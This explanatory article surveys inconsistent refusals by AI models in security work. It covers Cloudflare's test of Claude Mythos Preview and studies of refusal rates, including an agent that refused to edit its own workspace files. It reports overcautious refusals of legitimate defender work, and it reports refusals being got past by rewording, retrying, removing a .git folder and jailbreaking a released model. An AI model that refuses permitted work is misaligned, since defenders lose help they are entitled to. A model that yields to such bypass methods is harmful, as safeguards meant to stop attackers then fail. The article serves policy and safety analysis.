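# Inconsistent refusals by AI models in security research, and whether refusals can prevent misuse

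## What Cloudflare saw when an AI model refused security work

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can read software, find security flaws in it and write code that exploits them. Security teams use them to find and repair flaws before attackers do. Criminals and hostile governments can use the same models to carry out attacks, so developers train the models to refuse some requests, in whole or in part. In security work these refusals are often inconsistent. A model may refuse a task and then do it after a retry, a rewording or a change to a seemingly unrelated file. Defenders lose time to this, and it is a bigger problem for anyone who hopes that refusals will keep attackers from misusing capable models.

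One of the clearest accounts comes from Cloudflare, a company whose network sits in front of millions of websites and applications. Cloudflare's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a report dated 18 May, describes what happened when the company ran an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview over more than fifty of its own repositories. (A repository is the folder that holds a software project's code, documentation and settings.)

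Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced Mythos Preview on 7 April but did not release it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Britain's AI Security Institute also rated it a step up over earlier models in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Anthropic gave defenders access to the model through a programme called Project Glasswing, starting with about fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. It invited Cloudflare a few weeks before Cloudflare wrote its report. Cloudflare's copy lacked the additional safeguards that Anthropic and its competitors put around their public models, but it still refused some of the work.

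Cloudflare reported that the model refused to look for vulnerabilities in one project, then agreed to search the same code after something unrelated in the project's environment had changed. In another case, the model found and confirmed several serious memory bugs (errors in how a program handles the computer's memory, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of the machine) but refused to write a demonstration exploit for them. Staff got a different answer when they reframed the request, which presumably means the model wrote the exploit. Cloudflare also reported that an identical request could get different responses from one run to the next.

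Cloudflare discussed refusals in four short paragraphs of the report, without saying what the unrelated change was, how many refusals its staff met, or how often a second try succeeded. Four days later, it identified the change in a press release, which appears in MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Highlights Emerging Risks and Realities of Frontier AI Models in Cybersecurity* (2026). The change was deleting the hidden .git folder, where the version-control program Git stores past versions of a project's files, the names of the people who changed them, and their notes on why. Cloudflare added that the reasons for the model's refusals followed no policy it could see from the outside.

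*Too Dangerous to Release?*, a trade-press article in it-daily, also gives a reason for the refusal, which is that the model treated the request as a violation of rules against developing malware. Neither of Cloudflare's own texts includes this reason, and it may be a reporter's interpretation.

According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's progress report from the same week, Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. The refusals were therefore not frequent or persistent enough to stop the work. But the report has no figures on refusals, and the published figures don't show whether the model refused one request in ten or one in ten thousand.

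### The steps of vulnerability research

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use. Work on one usually has four steps: finding a suspected flaw, confirming that it is real, proving what an attacker could do with it, and fixing it. All four are dual use, meaning useful to both attackers and defenders, though in different ways.

Finding vulnerabilities is mostly a matter of reading code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic's security researchers used the model to do this. They put a program and its source code in a container with no internet connection and gave the model a prompt of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. To save effort, they first had the model rate every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug, then assigned separate copies of the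 model to different files, starting with the top-rated ones. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old bug that would let a stranger crash the machine remotely. An attacker would want the same findings and could get them the same way.

Somebody then has to check the findings, because Cloudflare found that a model asked to find bugs will report them whether or not the code has any, hedging with words like "possibly". Cloudflare used a second AI agent, with a different prompt, solely to try to disprove the first one's findings. Another agent then traced whether input from outside the system could reach a confirmed flaw in a shared library. These checks save defenders a lot of wasted repair work, but they also show intruders which flaws are worth pursuing.

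The third step causes most of the unease. An exploit is code that makes use of a vulnerability, and a proof of concept is an exploit written to show that the flaw is real. Defenders have good reasons to want one. Carlini and colleagues describe a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that they might have dismissed after reading the code, because a standard protection normally catches that kind of error. They learned that the protection was absent there only by trying to exploit the flaw. But the finished exploit could also give anyone on the internet complete control of an affected server without a password.

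Mythos Preview was far better at this step than its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, which had turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the team repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic was more concerned about this ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks than about the ability to find bugs.

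Fixing flaws can also help attackers, because a published patch shows where the hole was and many machines go without the patch for a long time. Carlini and colleagues tested this too, giving the model a list of 100 known Linux flaws. It picked out 40 that looked exploitable, and more than half of its attempts to turn them into working exploits succeeded. Repairs are also slow. Of the 530 high- or critical-severity bugs that Anthropic had reported to open-source maintainers by 22 May, the maintainers had patched 75.

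Cloudflare's two examples involve refusals at different steps. The model refused the .git request at the first step, and the other request at the third, after it had done the first two. It does not seem to refuse all exploit work, since Cloudflare lists proof-writing as one of the two abilities that most set Mythos Preview apart, and describes the model writing code to trigger a suspected bug, running it, and trying again when it failed. The exploit it refused may have gone further than those triggers, but Cloudflare does not say whether it did.

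### How a model comes to refuse

A language model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Before each token it processes its whole context, which is everything it has to read: the developer's instructions, the earlier messages, any files it has opened, the output of any commands it has run. From this it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The software around the model picks one at random in line with those probabilities, adds it to the context, and the process starts again. For a context c and a reply made of tokens t₁ to tₙ,

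P(reply | c) = P(t₁ | c) × P(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

A refusal is one of the kinds of reply a model can give, so every context has some chance of producing one. Suppose the chance is 30%. If ten people send the identical request, about three will be refused and seven will get help, and nothing about the people or the request explains the difference. The opening words strongly affect the rest of the reply, and one that begins with an apology will usually go on to decline. Long jobs can diverge even more because each command the model runs adds new text to its context, so two runs that began alike may soon be working from different material. An operator can reduce the randomness so that the software nearly always picks the most likely token. Repeated runs then look more alike, but a small change in the context can still change whether the model refuses.

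Cloudflare's engineers saw no relevant change between the refusal and the acceptance in the .git case, but the model's context may well have changed, since a model that lists a project's files or looks up its history will read some of what the .git folder holds. The folder may also have been irrelevant. If the model refuses a request with probability p regardless of the folder, then a refusal followed by an acceptance has probability p(1 − p), which is as high as 25% when p is one half. One refusal and one acceptance are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Ten tries with the folder and ten without would help considerably. Cloudflare may have run them, but it has published no such count.

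A model's chance of refusing a request comes mostly from training. In the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, which doesn't teach it to refuse anything reliably. Developers train it to refuse afterwards. Typically, they show it requests paired with good replies, some of which are refusals. Then they have it answer many more requests, get people or another AI model to score the answers against a written policy, and adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring answers more likely.

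Training makes a model more likely to refuse requests that share features with the bad requests in its training examples, rather than giving it a list of forbidden tasks. Those features may include the request's purpose, the word "exploit", or the look of a file. A request to demonstrate a memory bug for the software's owner shares much of its vocabulary with a request to break into somebody else's server, so developers who train hard against the second will usually get more refusals of the first. Cloudflare was testing its own code, so its examples are all false refusals, meaning refusals of legitimate requests.

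Cloudflare calls the model's refusals "organic" and "emergent", and compares them to the model's hacking skill, which Carlini and colleagues say Anthropic did not explicitly train. As an outsider, Cloudflare could hardly know how much of the refusing Anthropic intended and how much came from training on other kinds of harmful request. "Trained refusal" is a plainer term, because the behaviour comes from what the model learned in either case.

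### Other ways of saying no

People often use "refusal" for several other safeguards that work differently. A safety classifier is a separate, smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks what it classifies as harmful, even if the main model would have written it. With an account ban, the company closes the account of someone whose activity looks malicious, usually after some of that activity has already happened. It can base the ban on a pattern across many conversations that no single reply would reveal. An access rule, such as Project Glasswing, determines who may use the model at all. Someone who gets no help may not be able to tell which safeguard stopped them. Rewording a request may get past a trained refusal, but it won't give an outsider access to Glasswing.

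Developers can also change these layers separately. Anthropic later released one new model in two configurations. Claude Fable 5, for general use, has added safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, has the relevant safeguards lifted. In October 2026 Anthropic sorted the security professionals it has vetted into three tiers of access. In Cloudflare's test in the spring, the access rule had let the company in and the extra safeguards were absent, so its staff apparently encountered trained refusal on its own, which users of a public model rarely do.

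### What a boundary requires

Cloudflare concluded that the model's refusals are real but too inconsistent to be a "complete safety boundary" by themselves, and that any capable cyber model on general release needs further safeguards. The press release made a stronger claim, that refusals "aren't a reliable safety boundary". The first claim fits the evidence better, because a few anecdotes without rates can show that refusals sometimes fail but not how much misuse they prevent.

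Cloudflare sells defences that sit in front of vulnerable applications, and it says in the same report that its products apply the design principles it recommends, so it gains if readers expect attackers to have models like this one. But Anthropic took much the same view of its own product. It wrote in May that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models, and it gave that as its reason for holding them back (though such a warning also advertises the model). The following month, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic attributed part of the difficulty to dual use: a safeguard has to be strong enough to stop attackers and precise enough to let defenders through.

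A model's tendency to refuse describes what it usually does with the requests it usually gets. A safety boundary is a control that people can rely on to stop a given kind of request even when somebody repeatedly tries to get past it. If a model refuses a harmful request 90% of the time and each try is independent, the chance that at least one of ten tries gets through is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. At a 99% refusal rate, an attacker with a hundred tries has about a 63% chance. Real tries are not independent, and there are probably requests that a given model will refuse practically every time, but an attacker who rewords a request may do better than one who only repeats it. A high refusal rate is therefore rather weak evidence of security unless something else, such as an account ban, limits the number of tries.

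Somebody must also be able to state in advance where a boundary lies. Otherwise, testers do not know what to attack, and honest users cannot tell whether their work is allowed. Cloudflare could not say where the boundary was, even though it had the model, the code and a staff of security specialists.

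## Four positions on refusals in security work

Cloudflare concluded from the inconsistent refusals it encountered that refusals are worth keeping but need other safeguards alongside them. Others favor bigger changes. Several security firms and researchers want developers to loosen or lift refusals for people who defend computer systems. Researchers at Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, would keep refusals but change the criteria a model uses to decide when to refuse. In June 2026, the US government took the view that a sufficiently dangerous model should come off the market once someone shows a way past its safeguards.

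### Refusals as one layer among several

Anthropic argued for layered safeguards most fully when it released Fable 5, because it had to explain why it was putting a model it considered dangerous on general sale. Its case depends on distinguishing between jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. The company made the argument in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement of 9 June, and in Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, which it published three days later:

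1. Probably no developer can yet make a model that resists every jailbreak, and somebody will probably find a universal one eventually.
2. Each safeguard sometimes fails, but an attacker has to get past all of them: the model's training, the safety classifiers, and the monitoring that looks for misuse afterwards.
3. Together, the safeguards can keep most jailbreaks narrow and make universal ones slow and expensive to produce, so that the company has time to notice an attack and stop it.
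4. A narrow jailbreak limits what an attacker can do, and the ones that people have reported in Fable 5 unlocked nothing that other public models lacked.
5. A developer can therefore release a model once the layers bring its risk down to about that of models already in use. A narrow jailbreak is no reason to recall it.

The second step is to multiply the miss rates. Suppose trained refusals miss one harmful request in ten and a classifier misses one in a hundred. If the two fail independently, one harmful request in a thousand gets past both. But if the disguises that fool the classifier also fool the model, closer to one in a hundred gets through, and the trained refusals add almost no protection.

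Anthropic's classifiers also deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, in order to miss fewer harmful ones. Anthropic calls this a safety margin. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a minor jailbreak bypasses the safeguards only for requests within this margin, which are unlikely to be dangerous.

The severity of a jailbreak therefore matters, but the industry has no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic is drafting a measure with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores a jailbreak on how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes to use, and how easily others could get it. A jailbreak that attackers were already using to cripple a power grid would get an immediate response, while one that needs an expert and many retries, and finds only bugs a weaker model would also find,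 could wait.

Cloudflare holds a simpler version of this view, and also applies the idea of layers to the software under attack. It recommends blocking attackers from reaching a bug, designing applications so that one flaw doesn't give access to the rest, and being able to update every copy of a program at once. Unlike refusals, these measures work whichever model the attacker uses. Like Cloudflare, Anthropic has a commercial interest in its position, since it earns money from the releases its argument supports.

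### Refusals as a burden on defenders

A safety margin means refusing some legitimate requests on purpose. Cisco Talos, the threat-research arm of the technology company Cisco, calls the cost to defenders a "safety penalty". Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, make a similar complaint from Scale AI, a company that sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Their combined argument goes like this:

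1. Defenders have to study malware, trace exploits and probe their own systems, so their requests contain the same words as an attacker's.
2. A single request rarely shows which of the two wrote it, so a model that refuses attackers will refuse many defenders as well.
3. Attackers can pick a model that doesn't refuse, strip the refusals out of one that does, or jailbreak it. Most defenders have to work with the commercial models their organisations have approved.
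4. Delay costs defenders more. In the middle of a break-in they have no time to reword a request or do the work by hand, and an automated defensive agent may not be able to reword it at all.
5. Refusals therefore weaken defence more than attack, and people doing legitimate security work should meet fewer of them.

The conclusion compares how refusals affect defenders and attackers, but Campbell and colleagues measured only the effect on defenders, using requests from a competition in which students defend live systems. For attackers, the argument relies on the third step, especially on the quality of open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the maker's supervision. Cisco Talos believes that these models have closed most of the gap in reasoning. If they fell well behind again, attackers would lose capability by switching to them, and the argument would be weaker.

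The people who make this complaint want different remedies. Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, calls for "better guardrails" rather than their removal. Campbell wants models to reason about intent instead of reacting to vocabulary, and the surrounding system to signal authorisation to the model, since anyone can type that they have permission. Campbell also asks evaluators to test whole systems and to count wrongful refusals as well as harmful answers.

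Cisco Talos goes further and wants "operational sovereignty", meaning that an organisation decides for itself what its AI may do. One way is to run an open-weight model on the organisation's own machines, which is expensive and requires staff who are hard to find. A cheaper way is to keep the commercial model for most work and automatically send whatever it refuses to a smaller, unrestricted model. Cisco Talos points to the AI platform Hugging Face, which had to switch models in this way during a break-in in July 2026. Cisco Talos still wants safeguards, but it wants the organisation using the model to control them. That would suit an honest hospital or bank but wouldn't prevent misuse by a dishonest organisation, and Cisco Talos doesn't discuss how anyone would tell them apart.

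Many vulnerability researchers share the complaint. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, founder Katie Moussouris argues that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster, and that they need the best models available to do this.

### Deciding on the technical content

Irregular's researchers agree that present refusals block too many defenders, but they doubt that reading intent is the cure. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, start from the fact that users can lie:

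1. A user can easily fake the purpose of a request, and a model cannot reliably work out the real purpose from the text.
2. Bans on whole topics are too blunt, because the same topic covers both routine maintenance and sabotage.
3. The technical substance of a request stays the same whatever reason the user gives for it. Decisions based on substance would therefore be more consistent, and harder to influence with a cover story.
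4. A sensible decision weighs the harm that an answer could do in an attacker's hands against its value to defenders. Existing policies often leave this trade-off out or keep it implicit.
5. Developers train models to follow written policies, so a policy that rates requests by their technical content should produce better refusals.

For the fourth step, Linder and colleagues count harm and benefit differently. They assess harm one answer at a time, reasoning that a small fraction of attacks causes a disproportionate share of the damage and a single answer might advance one of those attacks. They add up benefit across everyone who makes similar requests, because many people each gain a little defensive value. They propose rating each request on five properties, including how much of an attack the answer would complete, and let each developer decide how much risk to accept.

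The researchers report that three leading models refused a request and then carried out the same actions when only the introduction differed. They have less evidence that their proposed policy would fix this inconsistency. Experts rated the example requests by hand, and the researchers did not train a model on the resulting policy. A model trained on it would still learn from examples and could still pick up on their wording.

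Irregular and Scale AI disagree about intent, since Campbell wants models to reason about it and Linder and colleagues think the text of a request can't reveal it. Their views on identity are closer. Linder and colleagues suggest that developers could verify users' identities and give better-verified users more freedom, which is similar to Campbell's wish for authorisation that doesn't depend on the user's word.

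### Withdrawing a model after a bypass

On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check nationalities in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. David Sacks, co-chair of the President's council of science advisers and formerly the administration's AI czar, defended the order on X the next day. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reproduces the start of the post, where Sacks introduces his account of conversations inside and outside government with "here is what I believe to be true". Sacks is well placed to know about these events, but his account is not an official finding.

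Sacks's argument, with one step that CyberScoop attributes to the administration as a whole (the fourth), is this:

1. Mythos has the abilities of a cyberweapon, and Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate it as one.
2. Fable 5 is built on the same model, so only its guardrails keep those abilities from the public.
3. A partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted had found a way through the guardrails.
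4. If researchers in the United States could get through, so could foreign adversaries.
5. It is hard to call a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon anything but serious. The developer should fix it or withdraw the model, and if it will do neither, the government should step in until the fix is ready.

By this account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to do one or the other, and acted "reluctantly" after he refused. Sacks thought the problem was easy to resolve and wrote that "the ball is in Anthropic's court". Fortune (2026) adds that the administration hoped Fable would return to general release as soon as possible. So Sacks was asking for a temporary withdrawal, which is much easier to defend than a permanent ban.

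Anthropic had already conceded much of this. It wrote at launch that Fable's abilities could cause serious damage without safeguards. The Decoder notes that Amodei warned in 2023 that "a jailbreak could be life or death". Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts, but says this order did not follow such a process.

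The main disagreement is over the third step. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed found a few minor, known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. On that view, somebody had got past a guardrail but had not gained access to a dangerous capability. Anthropic added that if the government recalled every model with a narrow jailbreak, developers would have to stop releasing new models.

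The government may also have had other reasons. In the letter giving the order, which Freifeld of Reuters saw, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. Tom's Hardware also relays a report that the White House suspected a China-linked group of already having access to Mythos, though Anthropic said officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Such access would be a reason to act even if the guardrails were perfect, which is a different argument from the one Sacks made.

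### The security leaders' open letter

Two days after the order, a group of security leaders responded with an open letter. According to SC Media, it was titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections" and addressed to Lutnick and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised the letter. AI Village, which has run public events at the hacker conference DEF CON to expose weaknesses in AI guardrails, helped draft it. The letter had just over 40 signatures that evening and nearly 150 by the time Axios published *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*.

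According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), the signatories argued that withdrawing Fable would not deny attackers the ability that had alarmed the government, because other models had it too, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's own older models and the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. Their other main argument was that withdrawal would take the best models away from defenders, "without any real risk to justify it". Stamos told Axios that the ability in question was writing proofs of concept, and that only the restricted Mythos models could turn these into fully autonomous attacks.

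AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls* argues that a rule requiring perfect resistance to jailbreaks would be impossible to apply consistently, because determined attackers can get past the guardrails of any language model. The group shares Lutnick's worry about such attackers and accepts that states may regulate AI companies.

Sacks had asked for a fix for one known bypass, not for perfection. But if people keep finding jailbreaks, as Anthropic expects, a rule that withdraws a model after each one would come close to requiring perfection. To avoid that, the rule needs a threshold of severity. The signatories would set it by what a bypass has actually enabled someone to do. Sacks seemed to set it by what the model behind the guardrails could do, treating a small bypass as a warning of a larger one. Both approaches are reasonable. A demonstration can understate how serious a bypass is,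 since the person who finds it may stop once they have made their point. But a trivial bypass does not make a powerful model as dangerous as it would be with no guardrails.

Moussouris, whom Anthropic had asked to review the research behind the order, made the separate objection that the requests that worked were defensive, so any attempt to block them would make the model worse at defence. Anthropic then fixed the bypass, as Sacks had said it could, by training a classifier to block the technique, and the government lifted its controls on 30 June. But the new classifier also blocked more of the harmless requests made during ordinary coding, so Moussouris was right that the fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

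### What all four positions accept

Despite this disagreement, nobody here claims that trained refusals alone are enough to make the most capable models safe. Cloudflare has written that they are not, and Anthropic lists training a model to decline as one of several mechanisms, none of them a perfect defence alone. Linder and colleagues call their framework for judging single requests "necessary but not sufficient", because an attacker can split an attack into small requests that each look harmless. They also want controls that assess many requests together.

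Scale AI's researchers don't directly address whether refusals are a sufficient defence, and they tested models from 2024, which were far weaker than Mythos. But they assume that attackers can jailbreak a model or use another one, in which case refusals are unlikely to be enough. Cisco Talos makes the same assumption more bluntly.

The government's acceptance is also inferred. In press reports, neither Sacks nor Lutnick discussed trained refusals separately. But Fable 5 had classifiers on top of its trained refusals, and if officials thought that combination inadequate after one bypass, they are unlikely to have trusted the refusals alone. They also let the less restricted model return first. Fortune (2026) reported on 27 June that Lutnick had cleared Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", a decision that relies more on who uses the model than on what it refuses to do.

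### The questions that divide them

Part of the remaining disagreement is about how much risk a society should accept, which no experiment will settle. But much of it depends on questions of fact:

1. Do refusals follow the task, or the words and files around it? Scale AI's complaint and Irregular's remedy both assume that the surroundings matter a great deal.
2. Can anyone outside the developer predict when a model will refuse? If not, refusals fail one of the requirements of a safety boundary.
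3. Can an attacker put text in code that makes an AI scanner refuse to examine it? Refusals would then be a weapon against defenders as well as a nuisance to them.
4. Do refusals hinder attackers more than defenders? Cisco Talos thinks they do the opposite. Anthropic's case requires that they, along with the other layers, cost attackers enough to justify the false refusals.
5. Can separate classifiers provide the boundary that trained refusals don't? Anthropic's decision to release Fable 5 depended heavily on them, and the dispute with Sacks was about how much one failure proves.
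6. Should the decision rest on the technical content of a request, its stated purpose or the identity of the person making it? Irregular prefers content and Scale AI wants models to understand purpose, but both leave room for identity, which a model cannot check by reading a prompt.

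## Do refusals follow the task or the words and files around it?

A model's chance of refusing depends on the task and everything else in its context. An AI agent looking for a bug may also read the project's README (its introductory file), folder names and code comments, and any of these can make it more or less likely to refuse.

An invented example shows how a small change can flip the outcome. Suppose a model adds up everything that counts for and against refusing into one score, s, and refuses with probability

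P(refuse) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

This is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A request for help with a memory bug scores 0.5, so the model refuses it 62% of the time. Wording the same request in attack vocabulary adds 1.0 to the score, which raises refusals to 82%. With the plain wording, a file in the folder that marks the code as a test project subtracts 1.2 from the original score, which lowers refusals to 33%. The task is the same in all three cases, but someone who tried each version once could easily see a mix of refusals and acceptances.

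A file's effect also depends on the starting score. At a score of 5, the model refuses 99.3% of the time, and the test-project file lowers that only to 97.8%. The surrounding words and files therefore matter most for borderline requests, which probably include a lot of dual-use security work. Real models don't keep a list of weights like this, and the effect of one file can depend on what else is in the context.

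### Scale AI's study of student defenders

Campbell and colleagues tried to measure such effects on real requests, using 2,390 prompts from a student competition, the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition. Every prompt came from a defender in a sanctioned event, so all 291 refusals (12.2% of the prompts) were false refusals.

They then searched the prompts for eleven attack terms, such as "exploit", "payload" and "shell", and for phrases that suggested authorisation, such as "blue team" (the defending side) or the competition's initials.

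| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| With an attack term | 30.5% |
| Without an attack term | 11.2% |
| With a claim of authorisation | 21.8% |
| The same tasks with the claim removed | 13.7% |
| Without a claim of authorisation | 11.6% |
| With an attack term and a claim | 50.0% |
| With an attack term but no claim | 28.7% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of requests, GPT-4o 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. Refusals also varied by task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about hardening (tightening a system's settings against attack), 34.3% about malware analysis, 22.7% about vulnerability assessment, 18.9% about responding to an incident and none about analysing logs. Campbell adds that models refused somewhat less often when a student described damage already under way, but that this difference disappeared once the prompt included an attack term or a claim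 of authorisation.

These figures are less reliable than they seem because the team detected refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. When three of the researchers checked 200 replies by hand, the search matched their judgments 80% of the time, but it flagged 50% of the replies as refusals while the researchers found 35%. Some of the phrases are also likely to appear in helpful answers. For example, a good answer about malware might well contain "potentially malicious", which the search always counted as a refusal. The over-counting could therefore be worst for prompts with attack terms, which would exaggerate the gap between 30.5% and 11.2%. The paper doesn't give separate error rates for the two groups.

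The main comparisons are also observational. The prompts without attack terms, which Campbell and colleagues call "semantically equivalent" to the others, are just the rest of the students' prompts. A student who writes "payload" may well be asking for something more dangerous than one who doesn't. The published rates also imply that only about 120 prompts contained an attack term, and that only about ten contained both a term and a claim of authorisation, so the 50.0% refusal rate for that smaller group represents roughly five refusals.

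The rewriting experiment is stronger because it compares the same tasks with and without the claim. But the team used a language model to rewrite the prompts, and in the one example they print, it changed other words too. They also don't report resending the original prompts. Campbell describes the rewritten prompts as ones the models had already refused, and some of those would have been answered if resent unchanged, since identical requests can get different answers. This may explain part of the fall from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues also describe rewriting refused prompts to remove the attack terms, but they give no refusal rates for that test.

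Campbell and colleagues' own classifiers weaken the keyword explanation further. The team trained them to predict refusals from different kinds of information about a prompt, and scored each one by its AUC (area under the curve). The AUC is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one, counting a tie as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1. A classifier given only information about attack terms and claims of authorisation scored 0.572, worse than one given only the type of model that was answering (0.623). A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers, scored 0.827.

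Attack terms nearly triple the refusal rate but predict little because they are rare. The rates imply that about 36 of the 291 refusals the students ran into involved a prompt with one of the eleven terms, so seven refusals in eight must have had some other trigger. The terms may still matter a lot where they occur.

The embedding result shows that refusals depended on the prompt in a fairly regular way, but it too leaves open which part of the prompt caused them, because an embedding mixes the task with its wording and stated purpose.

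### Tests on newer models

A better experiment keeps the request fixed and changes one thing. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more* describes a small experiment of this kind. Its author asked four models to rewrite the same 100 harmful questions as harmless ones, three times over, with and without that phrase. The phrase increased refusals from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied even with the phrase, and Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse but gave partial answers. This supports Scale AI's finding that giving a respectable reason can increase refusals, although the task wasn't security work and the models are now old.

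By contrast, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026) found no lasting refusals in 400 runs with four models. Every run described the work as authorised, so the experiment can't show what effect that claim had. The paper also shows that service failures can be miscounted as refusals. An earlier draft reported that Claude refused 42% of the time, apparently at random, but the final version withdraws the figure because the supposed refusals were capacity failures in Anthropic's service.

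*CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a replication on current models. It made three requests about each of 430 known vulnerabilities: explain the flaw, write a proof of concept, and write a full exploit. For 50 of the vulnerabilities, it also tested five models with four different introductions to the requests, each giving a plausible and legitimate setting for the work. The introductions barely affected three of the models. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with fewer of the requests that the researchers considered safe, down from 53.4% to between 37.0% and 50.7% depending on the introduction. GPT-5.6 Terra refused fewer risky requests, down from 54.5% to between 20.8% and 50.6%.

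The same few sentences made one model stricter and another more lenient, so Scale AI's result is not a general rule about how models treat a stated reason. Each model had only one run per request, so some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance.

It is also unclear how much of this reflects trained refusal. In the main experiment, 99.5% of the refusals by the seven closed models came from the provider's filters, which either stopped the request or handed it to another model. Only five of Opus 5.5's refusals were the model's own. A classifier, rather than the model itself, was therefore probably responding to the introductions, which suggests that separate safeguards can also be sensitive to what surrounds a task.

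In broad terms, refusals in the same data followed the task quite closely. GPT-6 Astra refused only 5 of 430 requests to explain a flaw, but all 860 requests for proofs of concept or exploits. Four other closed models also refused every request for a proof of concept or exploit.

Among the proofs of concept, the level of danger made little difference to refusals. Three security experts had rated each one by how much work an attacker would still have to do after getting it. GPT-5.6 Terra refused 4% of the less dangerous ones and 13% of the more dangerous ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 93.0% of the less dangerous ones and 75.8% of the more dangerous ones. The researchers asked for all of them in much the same way, so the refusals seem to have depended more on the kind of request than on what the finished code could do.

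*Permission Denied* (2026) ran coding agents on the same 89 tasks under three increasingly strict security policies. In four of the five set-ups, safety interventions (mostly refusals and provider flags) were about equally common under all three policies. Only Claude Opus 5's rate varied much. All 98 interventions occurred on 16 of the 89 tasks, and four tasks accounted for nearly half of them. The task mattered far more than the environment here, but stricter permissions don't look like an attack, so the result is weak evidence about environments that do.

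### Files, addresses and long contexts

It is hard to find experiments that change one file in a repository, keep the request the same and count the refusals. The nearest evidence is an observation in *1GC-7RC* (2026), a benchmark in which agents do machine-learning research on a single graphics card. In early trials, Claude Opus 4.7 occasionally mistook the files in its own workspace for untrusted third-party code that needed a malware check, then refused to edit them and got no work done. Nobody had asked it to do anything related to security, so the trigger must have been how the files looked to the model. The paper gives no rate for these refusals.

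The evidence is better for another piece of context, the address of the system under test. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) set up simple dummy websites with deliberate flaws and made them appear under the addresses of real ones, so attacking them would have harmed nobody. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.1 Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every time, Claude Opus 4.5 refused 85% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13% of the time. In some models' refusals, the stated reason was that the address belonged to a real production website.

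The researchers didn't publish refusal rates for the same dummy sites without the borrowed addresses, but they did publish a score that reveals how often the models succeeded there. Opus 4.5 succeeded more than 80% of the time, so it must have refused fewer than a fifth of those requests. Most of the difference in refusals therefore came from the address alone. Several of the researchers work for Gray Swan, which sells evaluations of this kind and benefits from evidence that present refusals work badly. But an effect this large would be hard to produce by choosing the tests carefully.

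Earlier messages are also part of the context. Saebo and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra both with a fresh start for each request and with its earlier work on the same vulnerability kept in context. There were 44 refusals with the fresh start and 41 with the earlier work. When the model kept its earlier work, its own refusals rose from one to six, while requests stopped by the provider's filter fell from 43 to 35. These are small numbers from a single run, and they may not mean much.

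A model's earlier refusal is also part of the text it reads, but how well that refusal predicts later ones varies widely between models. *BLINDSPOT* (2026) measured how often a model that had refused a dangerous request later carried it out in the same session, under continued pressure. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 8% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in no more than 10%, GPT-4o in more than a quarter, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 47%, and Mistral Large 3 in 60%.

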